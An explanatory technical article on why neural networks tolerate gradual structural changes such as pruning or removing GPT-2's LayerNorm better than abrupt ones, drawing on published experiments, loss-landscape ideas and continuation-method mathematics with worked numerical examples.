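# Why trained neural networks can survive gradual structural changes that break them when made all at once

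## What is a structural change to a trained network, and when has the network recovered from it?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple parts and fitted to data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers usually choose the parts first and then find the weights through training, but they can also change the parts afterwards. They may delete half the layers of a trained language model to make it cheaper to run, or replace a component that is hard to analyse with an easier one. Some of these changes break the network when made all at once but do little lasting harm when made in small steps with training in between. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found this with the normalization layers of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Explaining the difference requires some terminology and a careful definition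 of recovery.

### Training, and how to read a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, recalculates the slopes on fresh examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. The step size depends on a setting called the learning rate. The steps have to stay small because a slope describes the loss only near the current weights.

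Language models usually go through more than one round of training. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning continues for a shorter time on narrower data. Recovery training is further training during or after a structural change. It often resembles fine-tuning, though it can use tens of billions of words.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 3.0 when *p* is 0.05. An average loss of 3.0 over a long text therefore means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20,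 as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose an altered network has a loss of 3.05 where the original had 3.00. The typical probability of the right token has fallen from 4.98% to 4.74%, which is a small drop but not a negligible one. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 3.10, 2.81, 2.66 and 2.56 for the four sizes of GPT-2 on the same web text, and the largest model has about twelve times as many weights as the smallest. A gap of 0.05 is about a sixth of the difference between the two smallest models and half of the difference between the two largest. Heimersheim roughly equates it to the difference between a model with 117 million weights and one with 93 million.

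Nor is it noise. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, trained small models six times each from different random starts, and the losses of the unaltered models varied with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.0025. In terms of what a model can do, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pairs of models whose losses differed by 0.03 to 0.05, and the better one was ahead by about one percentage point of average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks. So 0.05 is a small but real cost, acceptable in a research model and unwelcome in a commercial one. (Losses are comparable only on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way.)

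### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer carries along a list of numbers, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. A stack of layers works on it, and each layer makes two additions. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified:

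h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention part and f(l) is the output of the feed-forward part. Attention combines information from the current token and the tokens before it, using several parallel units called heads. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. Feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The equation leaves out normalization layers, which rescale the stream to a standard size before it enters each part. After the last layer, a final map turns the stream into probabilities.

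Each layer adds its output to the stream, so if someone deletes a layer, the stream still carries the earlier layers' output to the later ones, without the deleted layer's contribution. The resulting error in the later layers' input may be large, because training fitted each of them to a sum that included the missing term.

### Removing, adding and replacing parts

A structural edit changes which parts a network has or how they compute, whereas ordinary training changes only the values of the weights. Most structural edits are removals, additions or replacements.

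Removing parts of a network is usually called pruning. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position, from structured pruning, which removes whole attention heads, channels or layers. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero. Xu and colleagues, for example, used structured pruning to cut Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 32 layers to 16, which reduced it from 8.0 to 4.5 billion weights.

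If a new layer is inserted in the middle of a network with its output weights all set to zero, it adds zero to the residual stream, and the network gives exactly the same outputs as before. This kind of edit is called function-preserving. The network has nothing to recover from, and further training can gradually put the new layer to use.

Replacement swaps an existing computation for a different one. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced each normalization layer with the S-shaped function tanh(αx), where the network learns the number α. Their transformers matched or beat the normalized versions. Making such a swap in a pretrained model is called retrofitting, and it is harder than building in the new structure from the start.

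The kinds of structural change overlap. Setting all of a head's weights to zero removes the head, and replacing any part means removing it and adding another in the same place.

### Two meanings of "gradual"

An abrupt edit happens in full at one training step, while a gradual schedule spreads the edit over many steps. The word "gradual" refers to two rather different procedures.

One way to make a structural change gradually is to change one part at a time. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 by switching off one normalization layer completely, training for a fixed number of steps, and then switching off the next. The change as a whole is gradual, but each edit is still abrupt, and the loss typically jumps after each one.

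The other is to change every part by degrees. This needs a gate, a number *g* that blends the old computation with the new one:

output = g · old(x) + (1 − g) · new(x)

When the gate g is 1, the network is the original, and when g is 0, the edit is complete. Kanavalau and colleagues used a single gate for all the normalization layers they wanted to remove and lowered it smoothly during training, so these layers all changed together, but only very slightly at each step. For most of that time, the network computed both versions of every affected layer.

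The two procedures can be combined. Heimersheim briefly tried fading out the layers individually, hoping for smaller jumps in the loss. Pruning can also be done either way. One can cut a fifth of the weights, retrain and cut again, or add a penalty to the loss that slowly pushes unimportant weights towards zero before cutting any. Evidence that one procedure works doesn't necessarily show that the other does, because going part by part limits how much of the network is disrupted at any moment, while a gate limits how much each part is disrupted.

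### Damage, recovery and what is left inside

When people ask whether a network "survived" an edit, they may mean how much damage the edit did immediately, how well the network performs after recovery training, or whether its original computations remain. A network can do well by one of these measures and fail another completely.

Xu and colleagues pretrained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, and it reached a perplexity of 9.0 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Then they removed about half of its weights all at once by making the layers narrower. Perplexity rose to 36,761.5, and average accuracy on the eight benchmarks fell from 68.6% to 33.5%, about what random guessing would score. After 50 billion tokens of recovery training, perplexity was 9.01 and accuracy was 66.3%.

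They also tried dropping half of the layers from the same model. This seemed to do much less damage at first, with a perplexity of 364.2 right after the cut, but after the same recovery training the model ended slightly worse, at 9.41 and 64.4%. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) reports more generally that performance before retraining barely correlates with performance after it, whereas performance after a tenth of the full retraining predicts the final result well. This casts a little doubt on the argument that gradual schedules work because they avoid spikes in the loss, since a spike does not by itself cause lasting damage.

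A network can also recover more fully on one measure than on another. The narrowed model regained almost exactly its original perplexity, but its accuracy stayed 2.3 points short. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) tested which abilities decline first when a chat-tuned Llama model loses attention heads and feed-forward channels. With 30% removed and no recovery training, its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, keeping over half of their original accuracy at 50%, and plain language modelling lasted longest. A pruned model can thus have a decent perplexity and still fail to answer in the requested form. Salim and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone does not reliably measure a compressed model's performance, which seems right and applies to other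 edits as well.

Good scores do not show that a network's mechanisms have survived. Mechanisms are identifiable computations inside the network, such as a group of neurons or heads that does a specific job. Earlier research had linked certain neurons in GPT-2 to regulating the model's confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive in the versions without normalization, although the loss had nearly returned to its old level. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a cheaper model, but it matters a good deal to someone who studied the original model and hopes that the findings carry over.

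### Recoverable under which recipe?

A network is recoverable if it can return to a specified level of performance with a specified recipe and budget for recovery training. Calling a network "unrecoverable" without specifying all three is incomplete, because a network that fails to recover under one recipe or budget may recover under another.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, show how easily recoverable damage can be mistaken for permanent damage, using a seven-layer toy network that recognises handwritten digits. The full network was 92.77% accurate. They removed 80% of its neurons and retrained it at a low learning rate, and its accuracy reached 90.54% after 90 passes through the data and 92.54% after 900. When they first adjusted the remaining weights so that signals would pass through the layers without shrinking, 90 passes were enough to restore the full 92.77%.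 A researcher who had tried only 90 passes without that adjustment would have reported a permanent loss of about two percentage points.

More training does not always complete a network's recovery. Baroni and colleagues kept fine-tuning their normalization-free models, expecting the small remaining gap to close, but it stayed about the same.

One way to find out whether a failure comes from the new structure or from how the network was changed into it is to train the new structure from random weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. One pruned network reached 72.56% accuracy when they fine-tuned its inherited weights and 73.03% when they trained it from random weights, compared with 73.31% for the unpruned original. The smaller structure could evidently perform almost as well as the original, and inheriting weights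 didn't help. The latter result turned out to depend on the fine-tuning recipe. Wang and colleagues objected that such comparisons had used poorly chosen learning rates for fine-tuning, and that with better ones, pruned networks that keep their inherited weights are more accurate than those trained from scratch.

Whether a pruned language model outperforms an identical structure trained from scratch depends on the training budget. With 50 billion training tokens each, the model that Xu and colleagues narrowed by pruning scored 66.3%, and the one trained from scratch scored 59.9%. The model trained from scratch reached 67.5% when it was given all 250 billion tokens that the pruned model had used over its whole history.

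The same reasoning applies to normalization. Heimersheim writes that freezing every normalization layer at once "breaks the model irreparably". But Zhu and colleagues' transformers perform very well with a tanh function in place of normalization, so good networks of roughly this kind exist. The difficulty is reaching one from the existing weights.

### The loss as a landscape

Researchers often describe that difficulty by picturing a hilly landscape in which each point on the map is one setting of all the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. (The real map has billions of directions, not two.) Gradient descent moves downhill, and a basin is a region from which it reaches the same low ground. If a straight line between two networks on low ground crosses a ridge, the ridge is called an error barrier. If the ground stays low along the whole line, the networks are linearly connected.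 A minimum is flat if the low ground around it is wide, and sharp if it is narrow.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measure the ridge, or barrier, between two sets of weights in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They blend the weights as αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, vary α from 0 to 1, and record the error of each blend. The height of the barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of its two ends. If it is under 2%, they count the networks as linearly connected, with no barrier between them. They copied image networks at various points in training and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. When the copies were made at the very start, the error between them mostly rose to the level of random guessing. Copies of a small network were linearly connected at the end of training if they were made after the first 3% of it, while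 a larger network had to be trained for 20% before copying.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) complain in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that "basin" is a looser word. They define it more strictly as a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, has nearly the same loss throughout, and has higher loss just outside. They found no loss barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to stay inside the basin that pretraining reached.

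Flatness can be measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. At the bottom of a basin, a step of length s in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². In the same network, a step of 0.1 might raise the loss by 0.005 in one direction, where λ is 1, and by 0.5 in another, where λ is 100. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, pushed the weights of large language models in random directions and saw almost no change in the tasks solved up to a certain distance, followed by collapse. In the worst direction they could find, even a tiny push caused collapse. The change is abrupt only when performance is measured by tasks solved; likelihood changes smoothly. A structural edit is neither a random push nor the worst one, so a wide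 basin is encouraging but does not guarantee that the network will survive.

Pruning weights makes the network jump to another point on the same loss landscape, and further training can then move it only through points where those weights remain zero. Replacing part of the network changes the landscape itself. The remaining weights keep their values, but the loss at those values changes, so a point that was at the bottom of a basin may now be halfway up a slope.

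## What happened when normalization was removed from GPT-2?

Removing GPT-2's normalization layers is the clearest direct example of a structural change that breaks a model when made all at once but does little harm when made in stages. Researchers want to remove these layers mainly because the layers make it harder to trace what each part of the model contributes to its output. The three main removal studies are not fully independent, since all three use GPT-2 and two share an author, Heimersheim.

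### Freezing the scale

GPT-2 uses a kind of normalization called LayerNorm. For each token, it takes the list of numbers x in the residual stream and computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the numbers in the list. Subtracting μ centres the list, and dividing by σ brings it to a standard size. The learned weights γ and β then stretch and shift each entry. An engineer can merge every operation except the division into the weights of the next part, because those operations are the same for every token, while σ differs from token to token.

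Removing LayerNorm therefore comes down to replacing σ with a fixed number σ̄, its average over many tokens:

Frozen(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

After this swap, the whole layer can disappear into the weights of the next part.

If σ were the same for every token, freezing it would change nothing. In GPT-2 it is fairly similar for most tokens, which is why Heimersheim thought the swap might work. But σ tends to be much larger for the first token of a text and for the special marker at the end of a text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and σ is 10 for the first and 1 for all the others. The average is 1.009. If σ is fixed at that average, the ordinary tokens come out about 1% too small, which hardly matters, but the first token comes out almost ten times too large. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's list is close to an order of magnitude larger than the others', so the 10 in this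 example is realistic. Heimersheim gave these unusual tokens a second fixed scale and removed this exception late in training.

### Five schedules for the same edit

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 25 normalization layers: one before each attention part, one before each feed-forward part and one at the end. Attention uses its input in two ways. Queries and keys determine how much each token attends to earlier ones, and values carry the information that attention copies. Heimersheim therefore split each normalization layer before attention in two, which made 37 pieces to freeze.

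When Heimersheim froze all the normalization pieces at once, the loss either became undefined through numerical overflow or stayed far above 20. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so these networks were strongly favoring wrong tokens. Freezing the pieces in stages sometimes raised the loss to about 20, but further training brought it back down.

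The table compares Heimersheim's five best schedules on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Each control is a GPT-2 that kept its normalization and was fine-tuned for a similar number of steps with the same type of learning-rate plan. One step covers about 490,000 tokens.

| Run | How the freezing went | Final loss | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 36 pieces together at step 50, the final layer at step 300 | 3.130 | 2.989 | 0.141 |
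| v2 | Feed-forward pieces together at step 50, query-key pieces one by one, value pieces together at step 350, the final layer at step 400 | 3.014 | 2.989 | 0.025 |
| v3 | One by one, from step 200 to step 1,640 | 3.010 | 2.978 | 0.032 |
| v4 | One by one, from step 200 to step 1,040 | 3.000 | 2.966 | 0.034 |
| v5 | One by one, from step 180 to step 660, then the exceptions for unusual tokens one by one until step 975 | 3.006 | 2.966 | 0.040 |

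The most abrupt schedule was clearly the worst, with a final loss even higher than the 3.095 of the original GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. Among the other schedules, slower was not reliably better. v5 gave every change its own training step, which avoided large spikes in the loss, but v4 finished slightly ahead. Heimersheim suspects that v5 still made its changes too close together. v2 did best relative to its own control, although it twice froze a dozen pieces at once. For v2 to v5, the differences from the controls are too similar to rank from single runs.

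The v1 run also weakens the claim that an abrupt edit breaks the model. It froze 36 of the 37 pieces in one step and still produced a working, though mediocre, language model. The all-at-once attempts may have failed because they also froze the last piece, or because of some other difference, such as the separate scales for unusual tokens. Heimersheim describes those attempts in one sentence and doesn't say whether they used the scales.

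Heimersheim described an early form of the work in a blog post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), which includes more of the trial and error. Freezing one group of layers typically raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, occasionally to 5, and 10 to 100 training steps brought it back down. When the loss jumped to about 8, the network usually did not recover. Some later runs recovered from a loss of 20, however, so the size of a jump seems to be a poor predictor of recovery.

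Heimersheim did not systematically search the possible orders of removal, and says the chosen one "felt right after a couple of tries". Freezing the final layer last caused only a small rise in loss. In a run that froze it first, the loss was still 3.138 after 400 steps, though that run also skipped the usual warm-up. The order in which the feed-forward pieces were removed, such as from the first layer upwards, made a difference during the process but not at the end.

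### Faster removal from larger models

Baroni and colleagues developed this recipe into a protocol that also works on the larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with its 1.5 billion weights. They removed normalization from the feed-forward pieces, going from the first layer to the last, then from the query-key pieces, then from the value pieces, and froze the final normalization layer at the end. Because the average of σ drifts as the weights change, they updated it throughout training and fixed it only when they made each removal. They did not use separate scales for unusual tokens.

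Their schedule was also much faster. In the smallest model they left two training steps between removals, or three for the value pieces, and finished the edit in 84 steps. Heimersheim's v4 had taken 960, including the steps spent withdrawing the exceptions. For the two largest models they used gaps of four and six steps. Gaps that were too short made training unstable, and longer ones wasted computing time.

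What made this pace possible was probably an additional term in the loss:

auxiliary loss = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

The average runs over all tokens, σ̂ is the mean of σ over the ordinary tokens in the current batch, and λ sets the term's weight. Baroni and colleagues applied the term only at the final normalization layer. It penalises differences in size between tokens, so training evens out their sizes, and freezing σ then changes the network less. The auxiliary loss therefore makes the edit smaller before it happens, rather than spreading the same edit over more steps. The term fell quickly at the start of training, and the spikes in the main loss became milder. An early version of the protocol without the term had worked on the smallest model but not on the larger ones.

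On OpenWebText, the models without normalization ended with losses 0.067, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.025 higher than those of their fine-tuned controls, from the smallest size to the largest. Longer training did not close these gaps. Training XL took 800 steps and the smallest model 300, so a twelvefold increase in weights needed less than three times as much data. On text unlike the training data, the XL model failed badly on a few sequences.

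Training with some layers frozen was less stable than ordinary fine-tuning, and in some runs the loss never came down. The usual cause was exploding gradients, where the computed slopes became so large that they pushed the weights far from useful values. This happened most often during removal of the value pieces, even though the largest spikes in the loss came earlier, with the feed-forward pieces.

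Near the end of the paper, Baroni and colleagues report that in some runs they could remove the feed-forward or the query-key normalization from all layers at once. Only the value normalization always had to be removed with gaps between layers. They give no losses for these runs, but if the observation holds up, most of the gradual schedule was unnecessary, and the risk of breaking the model was concentrated in one type of connection.

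The unusual tokens may explain why. A feed-forward part handles each token separately, so an oversized first token disturbs only its own position. Oversized keys can distort how a head divides its attention, but the shares still add up to one. Values have no such limit, so if the first token's values come out ten times too large, attention copies the error to every later token that attends to the first. In an original GPT-2 model, 55% of the heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. Heimersheim's v1 and v2 runs fit this explanation. Both had separate scales for unusual tokens, and both survived having all the value pieces frozen in one step. In the early experiments, Heimersheim could not remove normalization from the value path until the end-of-text marker shared the first token's larger scale. This explanation is an inference from scattered observations, and no experiment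 in these papers isolates the cause.

### Fading every layer at once

Kanavalau and colleagues took the other route, with one gate g for all the layers they wanted to remove. They call the method TaperNorm:

TaperNorm(h) = g · γ · h/r(h) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ · h

Here h is the token's list of numbers, and r(h) is their root mean square, which measures their overall size. The first term is ordinary normalization. In the second, the constant c replaces the division by r(h), and γ̃ starts as a copy of γ but trains separately. This formula is for RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm. The GPT-2 version also subtracts the mean and adds β. When g reaches 0, only multiplication by fixed numbers remains, which again merges into the next part of the network.

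The constant c should make the two terms agree as closely as possible when the fading begins. Kanavalau and colleagues choose the value that minimises the average squared difference between them:

c = average of (‖γh‖²/r(h)) ÷ average of ‖γh‖²

This is an average of 1/r(h) in which large tokens count for more. If every γ is 1, it simplifies to the average of r divided by the average of r². For the text of 1,000 tokens above, with r in place of σ, that gives 1.009/1.099, or 0.918. The ordinary tokens now come out 8% too small and the first token still comes out at 9.2 times its correct size, because no single constant can be right for both.

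The gate deals with this problem by giving the network time to adjust. When g has fallen to 0.98, the first token's size is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9.18, or about 1.16. Training can start to correct this 16% error and keep correcting as the gate closes. In the smallest GPT-2, the gate moved from 1 to 0 between steps 25 and 100 along a cosine curve, so it never changed by more than about 0.02 in one step. In XL, the gate closed between steps 50 and 700.

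Going part by part also protects the network. A frozen layer may let through a badly oversized token, but the layers that still have normalization bring the stream back to standard size before it enters the next part. This protection weakens as more layers are frozen, and freezing everything at once removes it completely.

### Why the final layer is a special case

Kanavalau and colleagues argue that only the last normalization layer performs what they call scale anchoring. Its output goes straight to the final map, which produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The model converts these scores into probabilities.

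Normalization gives the same result when a vector h is multiplied by any positive number α: Norm(αh) = Norm(h). Changing the length of h therefore doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent does not push h to become longer or shorter.

Without the final layer, the logits grow in proportion to h. Consider a model choosing between two tokens, with a logit of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other. The probability of the correct token is 88% and the loss is 0.127. Doubling h makes the logits 4 and 0, which raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about language. Kanavalau and colleagues prove the general case. If the correct token leads its nearest rival by a margin m and has probability p, then

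slope of the loss along h ≤ −(1 − p) · m

which is negative, so a small step of gradient descent makes h longer. They call the resulting growth logit chasing. It applies whenever the model's first choice is correct, and it weakens as p approaches 1 but never quite stops.

Their remedy is also an auxiliary loss, λ · average of (s − s*)², where s is the size of a token's vector just before the final layer. The target s* is the average size recorded before fading begins, and it stays fixed. If s grows beyond the target, this term pulls it back. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues looks almost identical, but its target comes from the current batch, so all the vectors could double in size without penalty as long as they stayed equal in size.

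Kanavalau and colleagues tested the argument on small models of 1 to 30 million weights, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. When they removed the final normalization layer without the fixed target, the logits grew rapidly. Adding the target largely suppressed this growth and brought the gradients close in size to those of models that kept the layer. The evidence for the mechanism is good at this scale, but removing the final layer was still more fragile than keeping it. At one model size, they excluded one of six runs from the average because its loss was unusually high.

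Scale anchoring may also help explain why Heimersheim got better results by removing the final normalization layer last, since the anchor stayed in place while everything else changed. But the argument is about drift over many steps, so it doesn't directly explain the size of an immediate jump in the loss.

### Part by part or by degrees?

Kanavalau and colleagues fine-tuned the four GPT-2 sizes with the hyperparameters of Baroni and colleagues and compared the results with the models that the earlier study had published. These are the losses on OpenWebText:

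| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | All layers removed part by part | All layers removed by degrees | By degrees, final layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

The two middle columns can be compared because both describe models with no normalization left. Fading normalization out gradually worked better for Small and Large, and removing it part by part worked better for Medium and XL. On a filtered collection of more varied text, fading was better by 0.02 to 0.03 for the three smaller sizes and tied for XL. Fading therefore has at most a slight advantage in these results, but the gate is simpler to schedule because it needs only a start and an end instead of a list of dozens of removal times.

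Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the two methods also differ in their auxiliary losses, in how they choose the fixed scale, and in the extra weights γ̃ that TaperNorm trains during the transition. Kanavalau and colleagues also reused settings that Baroni and colleagues had tuned for a different procedure, which could have put fading at a disadvantage. Each GPT-2 result is a single number, with no repeated runs to measure random variation.

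A bigger omission is a serious attempt at the abrupt edit. Heimersheim's failures show only that freezing everything at once does not work with that recipe, which used a learning rate six times as high as the one Baroni and colleagues later chose for XL. An obvious test would be to even out the token sizes with an auxiliary loss first, choose c carefully, and then close the gate in a single step at a low learning rate. Kanavalau and colleagues report no such run, so we cannot tell how much of their success came from the slow gate and how much from the better preparation.

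The case for some kind of gradual schedule is still fairly strong. Two different schedules succeeded where the abrupt edit had failed, and v1, the most abrupt of the successful runs, ended with a gap several times larger than those of the staged runs. But the schedule seems to matter mostly for keeping the network from breaking during the transition. Slowing the change further brought little detectable benefit in these experiments. In the models trained on children's stories, the gate closed over 95% of the training run, which is about as slow as a schedule can be, and the loss still ended 0.7% to 1.5% above normal. Some of that extra loss apparently comes from the lack of normalization itself rather than from how it was removed.

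### Newer removals

The most recent removal used a much longer schedule. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) wanted a model simple enough for mathematical proofs about parts of its behaviour. Somani started with a network the size of GPT-2 Small that already had a sparser form of attention and a simpler feed-forward function. Its 25 normalization layers were replaced in sequence over the first 3,400 of 5,000 training steps, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

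This is the smallest drop in performance reported for a model of that size, and it might mean that taking longer helps after all. However, Somani compares the result with the model as it was before those 5,000 steps. The extra 1.3 billion tokens of training could have improved the model by themselves and hidden part of the damage. Heimersheim, like Baroni and colleagues, avoided this problem by giving the control models the same kind of fine-tuning. Each layer needs its own fixed scale because the average σ, as measured by Somani, was about ten times larger near the output than in the early layers.

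Replacing one kind of normalization with another is far easier than removing normalization altogether. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) describes converting Orion, a pretrained language model, to the Llama design, which uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. The conversion copies γ and drops β in one step, which works because it barely changes what the network computes. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, but in Orion the mean is already close to zero. The copied weights are within 1.9% of the best possible ones, and later training compensates for the small remaining error. RMSNorm still divides each token by its size, so the oversized tokens that caused so much trouble in GPT-2 are harmless here.

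Whether full removal would work on current models is unknown. These models are far larger than GPT-2 XL, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that they did not test their method on the extreme activations seen in modern language models. Baroni and colleagues have narrowed their claim. In their 2025 paper, they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the version for the ICLR conference in April 2026, titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they say only that it is not essential "in these models". The conference slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and what makes training unstable during removal.

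## Why can training follow a slow change but not a sudden one?

The GPT-2 experiments did not show how much of their success came from changing the network slowly. A branch of mathematics called continuation, or homotopy, studies how to follow the solution of a problem as the problem changes. It gives conditions under which a slow change works and a sudden one fails, and describes cases where the change fails however slowly it is made.

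### How a minimum moves

Let f(w, t) be the loss of a network with weights w when the edit is a fraction t complete. The network is the original at t = 0 and fully edited at t = 1. With a gate g that fades out normalization, t is 1 − g. This family of losses is a continuation path.

At a minimum w\*(t), the slope of the loss is zero in every direction:

∇f(w\*(t), t) = 0

If the weights are to stay at the minimum, this has to remain true as t changes. Differentiating with respect to t gives H · dw\*/dt + ∂∇f/∂t = 0, and therefore

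dw\*/dt = −H⁻¹ · ∂∇f/∂t

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. The factor ∂∇f/∂t is the slope that a little more of the edit creates at the old minimum, and dividing by the curvature turns that slope into a distance. A slope of 1 shifts the minimum by 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100, and by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01. (The same matrix also limits how much a single pruning cut can safely remove.)

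This calculation is valid if no direction has zero curvature. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that exactly one smooth curve of solutions passes through the current solution, but only within a small neighbourhood. Pathak and Paffenroth (2025) apply the theorem to neural networks in *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* and know of no comparable result for the whole curve.

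### How far training lags behind

Gradient descent doesn't calculate where the minimum will go. It takes small downhill steps and trails behind. Suppose the curvature is at least μ in every direction and the step size η is small enough to avoid overshooting. Each training step then shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of 1 − ημ or better. If the minimum moves at most v per step, then

new lag ≤ (1 − ημ) · old lag + v

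The lag stops growing when the distance gained in a step, ημ times the lag, equals the distance lost, v. So a network that starts at the minimum never falls further behind than

lag = v/(ημ)

Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020), in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, prove that this bound cannot be improved. For any permitted step size, they construct a moving bowl whose minimum gradient descent trails by exactly this distance.

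Suppose an edit moves the minimum by a total of 10, the basin has a radius of 1, and ημ is 0.01. An abrupt edit leaves the weights 10 away from the new minimum, outside its basin. If the edit takes 100 steps, the lag can still reach 6.3 by the end. If it takes T steps, v is 10/T and the lag is at most 1,000/T, so about 1,000 steps are enough to keep the weights in the basin.

Going slower than that brings little lasting benefit. A schedule of 2,000 steps halves the lag, but both schedules keep the weights inside the basin. Once the edit is complete, the minimum stops moving, and about 460 more steps reduce the remaining lag to a hundredth of its size. Similarly, in the GPT-2 results, only the most abrupt of the successful schedules was clearly worse than the rest.

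Real training estimates each slope from a limited batch of examples, which adds noise. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, show that the average squared distance to a moving minimum is at most a constant times

(1 − ημ)ᵏ · D² + ηs²/μ + (v/(ημ))²

where D is the starting distance, k the number of steps and s² the variance of the noise. The first term fades with time. The second gets worse with a large step size and the third with a small one, so the best step size lies in between and is proportional to v^(2/3). If an engineer makes an edit eight times slower, the best learning rate becomes four times smaller, and the last two terms together fall to a quarter. With the old learning rate they would fall by only about a third. Comparing a fast and a slow schedule at the same learning rate can therefore understate what the slow one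 could achieve.

### Three jumps succeed where two fail

These bounds assume a single bowl-shaped valley, where training can fall behind but cannot get stuck. Getting stuck takes at least two valleys, as in this loss with a single weight:

f(w, t) = min{½(w − 4t)², 1 + ½w²}

The first expression describes a valley whose floor has a loss of 0 and moves from w = 0 to w = 4 during the edit. The second describes a valley that stays at w = 0 and whose floor has a loss of 1. The border between them is at w = 2t − 1/(4t), with the moving valley on the right. For the table, training starts from w = 0 and runs to convergence after each jump in t.

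| Schedule | t after the jump | Border | w at the jump | Loss right after the jump | w after training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two jumps | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three jumps | 1/3 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| | 2/3 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.67 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 4 | 0 |

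The losses right after the jumps are nearly the same, 1 and 0.89, although one schedule fails completely and another succeeds completely. The outcome depends on which side of the border the weight is on, which is hard to tell from the loss. This may be why the size of a spike predicted recovery so poorly in GPT-2.

Two jumps of unequal size would not work either. A first jump beyond t = 0.354 leaves the weight on the wrong side, and a final jump to t = 1 works only from t = 0.4375 or later. After a first jump to t = 1/3, the second could go as far as t = 0.82. This edit is most sensitive to large jumps at the start, so equal steps are not the most efficient schedule.

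Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, call this kind of failure rate-induced tipping. The stable state still exists, but conditions change too fast for the system to follow it. They prove that a slow enough change always succeeds if the state remains stable the whole way. For systems with one variable, they also show that speed doesn't matter as long as the current basin always contains every earlier position of the stable state. The toy breaks this condition once t passes 0.354. Orion's change of normalization barely altered the network's outputs, so it probably satisfied a similar condition, which would explain why one step was enough.

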